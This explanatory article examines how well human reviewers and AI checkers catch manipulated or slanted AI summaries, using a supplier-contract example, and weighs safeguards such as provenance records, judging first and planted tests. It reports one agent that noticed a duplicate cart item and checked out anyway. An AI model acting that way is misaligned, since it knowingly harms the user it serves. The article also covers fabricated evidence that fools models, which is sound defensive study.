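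People also avoided deceptions without recognising them. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This caution is useful, but every website in the study contained a deception, so stopping too often carried no penalty. On ordinary websites, the same habit would produce false alarms, and the study can't show how many.

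Supervisors noticed less of what was on the page. They reported no deceptive design in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which took attention away from the website. A manager who reads a summary that ranks Birch first may similarly focus on Birch and hardly look at Alder.

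### Slant without an attacker

A language model can slant a summary just by shortening a text in its usual way, even if nobody has interfered. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found that summaries by language models changed the sentiment of the original reviews in 26.5% of cases. For instance, a summary might make a mixed review sound positive by leaving out the complaints.

If a similar share of supplier summaries were slanted, the 1,000 decisions would include 265 slanted summaries instead of 10 manipulated ones. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30% would catch 159 of them and raise about 220 false alarms, so precision would be 42% instead of 2%. But the reviewer would approve the other 106, which would be about one in six of all the summaries approved. These numbers are only an illustration, because the hit and false-positive rates come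 from an experiment with deliberate manipulation and a change in sentiment doesn't always change the decision.

For the decision itself, the reviewer usually doesn't need to know whether a slant was intended. The manager needs the figures that put Birch's progress in context, whoever or whatever left them out. Checking the summary against the delivery log corrects both intended and unintended slants. "Does this summary match the records?" is therefore a better question for a reviewer than "Did someone tamper with this?", because it applies to more cases and the reviewer can answer it without guessing at anyone's motives.

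The cause of a slanted summary matters afterwards because it affects how the company should respond. If the model tends to leave out complaints, the company can change its instructions or use another model. If somebody planted a forged audit, the forgery may have affected other decisions, and the forger may try again. The manager can report a slanted summary, but finding the cause requires people who can inspect the system's sources and compare many summaries.

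### How much is an approval worth?

A reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that the information behind a decision was sound. In the calculation, approval reduced the odds of manipulation by only about half, and by about 5% for the discouraged reviewer. An organisation is mistaken to treat a signature as proof that someone has checked the sources, unless the reviewer opened them.

Human review can still be useful. The experiments mostly tested whether people with little knowledge of their own can judge an AI's output, and people contribute most when they know something the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues describe a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But when people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either.

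An older experiment that seemed to show good oversight may have worked for the same reason. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed questions with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who sent fewer messages got more answers right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they could and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This involves little scrutiny of the model, and will help less as models cover more of what people know. But a model is unlikely to contain some of what people know, such as what the workshop foreman said last month about Birch's cables.

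People also notice when a result isn't what they wanted. On the website that added an extra item to the cart, 70% of the people working alone avoided the deception. One of the agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, noted the duplicate in its written reasoning but checked out anyway. The purchasing manager could notice that the contract covers twice as many cables as the factory needs, even without knowing whether the summary was honest.

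Reviewers also do work that doesn't depend on detecting anything. Someone has to decide whether a lower price is worth a greater risk of late deliveries, be available to a supplier who wants to contest the decision, and be able to stop a contract when a doubt comes up, even if the doubt turns out to be mistaken. The manager can do all of this from a one-page summary, but has to open the delivery log to vouch for the 98% figure.

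## Which safeguards rely less on the reviewer noticing?

Opening the delivery log works even when nothing in the summary looks suspicious, because the manager only has to compare two numbers. Other safeguards also depend less, to some degree, on the reviewer noticing something wrong. A company can have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice, have software check where documents came from, or have a second AI look for errors. It can also measure how much its reviewers catch and prepare for the manipulations they miss.

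### Something to compare the summary with

Radiologists did better with a real X-ray beside the fake, and shoppers moved towards customer reviews that contradicted a slanted AI summary. But reviewers who check this kind of comparison only when suspicious still have to notice something first.

Making the comparison part of the approval is safer. The contract form could have a blank field for each supplier's on-time rate, which the manager has to fill in from the company's own log of goods received. Anyone who writes 88% next to the summary's 98% will probably see the problem, whatever they thought of Birch before.

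A fixed list of questions, such as whether each supplier has recalled any products, can reveal omissions. It can also expose slanted framing if it includes questions about the current share of late deliveries as well as the trend. It won't help with problems that the people who wrote it didn't think of.

All this takes time, which the company hoped to save by using summaries. The method also fails when the records are missing or false. The log has no entries for a supplier the company has never used, and someone who can edit the log can make it match the summary.

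More detail from the same AI system is no substitute for safeguards that rely less on the reviewer noticing a problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with displays that broke an AI's advice into parts or added explanations. People overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases. The richer displays changed how often people followed the AI when it was right, but didn't help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

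The manager could also order a second summary, but its value depends on where its documents come from. Suppose someone has put the forged audit of Birch in the company's shared folder. A second model that reads that folder will find the same audit, and its summary will favor Birch too. The summaries would agree whether the audit was real or forged, so their agreement isn't evidence that it's real.

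Now suppose a colleague gathers the documents for the second summary separately, by contacting each supplier's auditors and other customers. If this search would always find a genuine audit but would find a forged one only one time in ten, then finding the audit again cuts the odds that it is forged to a tenth of what they were.

Switching to another model doesn't solve the problem if both models rely on the same source. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models false claims with fabricated evidence, which an AI system had revised until it seemed credible. The models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). For the subtlest claims, the evidence raised the average rating in all seven models, for example from 1.94 to 3.91 in GPT-5 and from 2.00 to 3.39 in the much smaller Llama3-8B. A manager who asked all seven about a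 well-forged audit could get the same wrong answer from each.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer can study the records and write down a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, so it can't influence their reading of the records.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether doing a task without AI first protects people from the AI's errors. In their third experiment, 197 people looked at images of invented tissue samples and judged whether each had more dark or light cells. About half of them classified 40 samples alone, then 40 more with an AI's recommendation above each image. The AI was wrong about every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right about the rest.

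People who first worked alone misjudged 7% of the samples of this type. When they then used the AI, they misjudged 37%, the same share as people who had used it from the start, even though they knew the rule and had just applied it successfully. Across both groups, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

These people had practised beforehand, but they hadn't judged each sample before seeing the recommendation for it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the stricter safeguard of having people judge first. In the study, 150 people in Spain read testimony from three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

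In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. The first group then saw the assessment too and had to confirm or change it. At this step, only 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, about 30% of each group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

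The advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it persuaded them. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people who had judged first adopted the wrong verdict, while 32 chose "medium". Similarly, a manager who has picked Alder from the records may start to doubt that choice after reading a glowing summary of Birch.

The first judgement was better than the final one, so a company should record it and not let the same person overwrite it. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party settle disagreements between the person and the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which a person and an AI decided independently and a second person broke ties. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice because it accepted more of the AI's correct decisions, but it didn't filter out more of the wrong ones. Against manipulation, a tiebreaker would probably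 also need better evidence, such as access to the delivery log.

Reviewers can also answer smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared this with showing people the model's two leading answers, on questions where the model had low confidence. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the model was right, but only by a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was wrong. Answering the smaller questions didn't produce this imbalance. The empty field on the contract form works similarly if the manager fills it in before opening the summary.

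Judging first also gives people a chance to admit that they don't know. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to judge about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. If the manager writes "can't separate Alder and Birch" before reading the summary, a colleague knows that the case needs more work.

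Reviewers who form their own view before seeing the AI's may get less out of good advice. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. They scored 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it after forming their own view, and 85% when they consulted it first. The last two scores didn't differ significantly overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Nobody had tampered with that AI. Judging first may therefore make decisions somewhat worse when the advice is sound, in exchange for protection when it has been manipulated, so a company might reserve it for large contracts.

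### Records of where documents came from

Comparing the summary with a delivery report doesn't help if someone has edited the report. A provenance record lets people verify where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. One open standard for these records, Content Credentials from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), covers documents as well as photos, video and audio.

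A camera or program that supports the standard records when and where it created a file, and what edits it made. It also computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact content, and signs the whole record with a secret key. If somebody later changes 88% to 98% in the file, the hash no longer matches. Software can detect the mismatch, so the manager doesn't have to notice the change.

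The bicycle maker could ask auditors to sign their reports and have its warehouse system sign the delivery log. Software could then keep any document without a valid signature out of the collection the model reads. The software would also have to check who signed, because a forger can put a valid signature of their own on a fake audit. To sign as the real auditor, the forger would have to steal the auditor's key.

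C2PA states that provenance information can't establish whether content is true. People can also remove the provenance record, or leave it incomplete, for instance by cropping a picture with a program that doesn't support the standard. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless nearly everyone supplies one. The main difficulty is getting every supplier and auditor to provide these records.

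Summaries are harder to check because they combine many documents. Content Credentials can list these documents as "ingredients", each with its own record. But the finished file usually doesn't include the documents, so a reader can see that software validated each one earlier but can't repeat the check.

For this reason, the company should keep its own source log, with the exact version of each document the search component fetched and the system prompt the model received. An investigator could then find a hidden instruction to favour Birch, or open the delivery report cited as the source of the 98% figure and see that it gives 88%.

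Provenance records can't show whether someone selected the true records fairly. For example, the claim that Birch halved its late deliveries may rest on two genuine, signed reports that were selected unfairly. A source log helps a little more with omissions, because it may list a recall notice that the model received but left out. Someone still has to look for the notice, though.

The argument for provenance records is that cryptography makes changes detectable. We can't infer from this how much the records improve decisions made with AI summaries.

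### A second AI as checker

An AI checker can compare every figure in a summary with hundreds of pages of records without getting tired. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as checkers. In each of 19 tasks, a user wanted a restaurant that met several criteria, such as a low price, good food and good service. Another AI had supposedly recommended a restaurant, which either met all the criteria or failed exactly one. The checker read customer reviews, then accepted or rejected the recommendation.

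The researchers also varied the "procedural trace", an account of how the first AI had supposedly reached its answer. Each recommendation had no trace, a short one or a detailed one. When the recommendation was wrong, the most detailed trace included a false claim that the AI had double-checked the criterion the restaurant failed.

Such assurances didn't lead checkers to accept more errors. Across 4,551 judgements, the checkers rejected over 99% of the wrong recommendations with or without a trace, and nearly always named the right fault. But when the reviews didn't identify the restaurant they described, the false-positive rate rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a detailed one. The checkers' ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones stayed roughly the same (d′ was 2.4 without a trace and 2.7 with a detailed one), so they had mainly become more inclined to reject recommendations.

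In about 60% of the false alarms, the checker's stated reason was that the review didn't identify the restaurant. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this reason. With the most elaborate trace, the change also cut one model's false-positive rate from 96% to 65% and another's from 58% to 30%. The equivalent for the supplier summaries would be to label every passage with the supplier and source document.

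Half of the recommendations in this study were wrong, but manipulated supplier summaries are presumably rare. The table applies some of the study's rates to the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, ten of which are based on manipulated information, assuming that the AI checker catches all ten.

| Checker | False-positive rate | False alarms | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reviewer from the earlier example, who catches six | 30% | 297 | 2.0% |
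| AI average, detailed trace, no labels | 60% | 594 | 1.7% |
| AI average, no trace, no labels | 39% | 386 | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3, no trace, labels | 5% | about 50 | about 17% |

The last row would be a great improvement, but it comes from one model on 19 restaurant tasks. It also depends on one of the reviews exposing the error. Chen and colleagues built every task that way, so they didn't test hidden errors. An AI checker can find the 88% if it has the delivery log, but with only the summary it is in the same position as the manager. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, where the evidence itself was poisoned, AI agents had a false-positive rate of 48%.

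Finding a contradiction also isn't enough if the same model then makes the decision. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) had models answer a series of questions on topics such as health and finance while misleading documents accumulated among their sources, and then recommend an action. The smaller models were about as likely to recommend something dangerous whether or not they had pointed out the contradiction.

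Inviting the largest model tested to express uncertainty raised the share of its replies that acknowledged a contradiction from 43% to 92%, but the share of dangerous recommendations fell only from 94% to 87%. Those last two figures are much too high, because another language model judged what was dangerous, and such judges flagged two to four times as many replies as people did. Human ratings of a smaller sample supported the general pattern. Most of the models tested were small, and newer ones may do better.

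The company can set the software to hold the contract if the checker reports any contradiction about Birch, whatever the checker recommends, and to release it only after a person has looked at the records. However, a high false-positive rate would hold up many good contracts.

Wan and colleagues instead had a second model write a warning about the deceptive intent behind a piece of evidence. The model judging the claim read this warning before the evidence. On average, the warnings lowered belief in false claims by 8% to 41%, depending on the models involved. When GPT-5 judged the subtlest claims, the fabricated evidence raised its belief rating from 1.94 to 3.91, and the best warnings lowered it to 2.81, reversing a little over half of the increase. Those warnings came from GPT-4.1, which had also written the fabricated evidence. Warnings from two other models reversed only 20% to 27% of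 the increase.

The main experiment used only false claims, so we can't tell whether such warnings would also make a model doubt true ones, which could easily happen. The researchers report that GPT-5 identified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim, and they take this to show that intent is recognisable. But a genuine audit that praises Birch also supports a claim about Birch, so this result doesn't show that a model can tell fabricated evidence from genuine evidence.

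A checker is also less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured how strongly errors coincided on AI safety tasks, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (complete overlap). Two models from different companies scored 0.60, while a model and a group of three people scored 0.41. An AI checker is therefore more useful alongside a human reviewer than in place of one.

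### Planted test cases

A company can't learn its reviewers' hit rate from real manipulations, because these are rare and nobody counts the ones that reviewers miss. Airports have the same problem with weapons in baggage. Many airports use threat image projection, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) examined at a European airport in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

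Some airport screening software inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who miss it find out, which gives them feedback they almost never get from real threats. The extra images should also counteract the tendency to overlook rare things. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

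The average hit rate at this airport was 88%, which probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find. When 51 of them rated a sample of 600 test images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic, a figure the researchers corrected for how they had drawn the sample. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who do well on planted images also tend to do well in certification tests, so planting images is better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many weapons they'll miss.

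A hit rate doesn't measure the extra work that false alarms create. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that each flagged bag must be searched again, typically by hand and with a test for traces of explosives.

The bicycle maker should therefore plant test summaries among the manager's normal work, some that a colleague has altered and some that a colleague has carefully checked and found accurate. The colleague should reveal each test right after the manager's verdict, before anyone signs a contract.

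Twenty altered summaries a year would give only a rough measurement. If the manager catches 12, the hit rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. But the tests would also triple the number of manipulated summaries in the example, from 10 to 30. If the manager wrongly flags 30% of the other 990, about 6% of flags would be correct, up from 2% without the tests, which may make it easier to stay alert.

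Planted cases show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of manipulation that a company thinks to imitate. If the planted cases are clumsy, reviewers learn to recognise them as tests, and a reviewer who expects tests may mistake a real forgery for one. The evidence for planted cases comes from X-ray images, so their benefit for AI-assisted decisions is an inference.

### A fresh decision after the discovery

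Some manipulations will get through, so the company needs a plan for when someone discovers one. If someone discovers the forged audit, the IT department should remove it from the collection and use the source log to list every decision whose summary drew on it. Without a log, the company may have to reopen every decision made since the forgery arrived. It can put any unsigned contracts on hold.

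The purchasing manager knows the case best, but may repeat the AI's errors when deciding again without it. Vicente and Matute found that people kept making an AI's errors after losing access to it. In the third experiment, the half who began with the AI misjudged 37% of the misleading samples with it and 33% afterwards without it. People who began without the AI had misjudged only 7%. In the second experiment, the error rate fell from 35% to 18% after the AI was gone, but people who had never had the AI had an error rate of 5%.

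The influence also spread to new cases. Five samples in the third experiment had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was correct. The AI never gave advice on these samples. People who had already used the AI classified 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias on average, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't used it yet. The manager's opinion of Birch could similarly affect the next contract.

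Nobody had told these participants which samples the AI got wrong, so a manager who knows about the forged audit may do better. But many people who believed a video was fake still relied on it. The company should therefore ask somebody who hasn't seen the manipulated summary.

This person should get the verified records, without the old summary, the manager's notes or the name of the chosen supplier. It would also be better not to say which supplier the forgery favoured, since that could bias the new decision against Birch even if Birch wasn't involved. Someone else can investigate who forged the audit and whether that should disqualify a supplier.

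If the second person also chooses Birch, the company can keep the contract. If that person chooses Alder, the company still has to weigh Alder's advantages against the cost of cancelling.

There may be nobody suitable to make a fresh decision. A small firm may have nobody else who knows brake cables, or everyone in the office may already know who won the contract. A fresh decision could also be wrong if the records behind it contain another forgery. The experiments support keeping the original decider out of the fresh decision, but they didn't test this procedure.

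### Which manipulations can each safeguard reveal?

The table leaves out planted cases, which measure how well reviewers do, and fresh decisions, which repair the damage. "Tested" means researchers have tried something similar with AI-assisted decisions or AI recommendations, even if the safeguard worked only partly. The experiments on judging first used wrong recommendations but none of the four kinds of manipulation, so all the entries for that safeguard are inferences.

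| Manipulation | Comparator | Judging first | Provenance record | AI checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication (the invented audit) | The auditor has no record of it. *Inference* | The manager ranks Birch lower before reading about the audit. *Inference* | The audit lacks the auditor's signature. *Inference* | A warning about intent weakens its effect. *Tested on models, with false news claims* |
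| Alteration (98% instead of 88%) | The company's log gives 88%. *Inference* | The manager has already looked up the 88%. *Inference* | An edited report no longer matches its hash, or the source log leads to the original. *Inference* | The checker finds the mismatch if it has the log. *Tested, with restaurant recommendations* |
| Omission (the missing recall) | A fixed list of questions includes recalls. *Inference* | The manager has already asked about recalls. *Inference* | The source log lists a recall notice that the summary leaves out. *Inference* | The checker searches the full records for recalls. *Inference* |
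| Slanted framing ("halved its late deliveries") | The full figures supply the context. *Tested, with product reviews* | The manager has already compared the rates. *Inference* | None, if every source is genuine. *Inference* | The checker points out the missing comparison. *Inference* |
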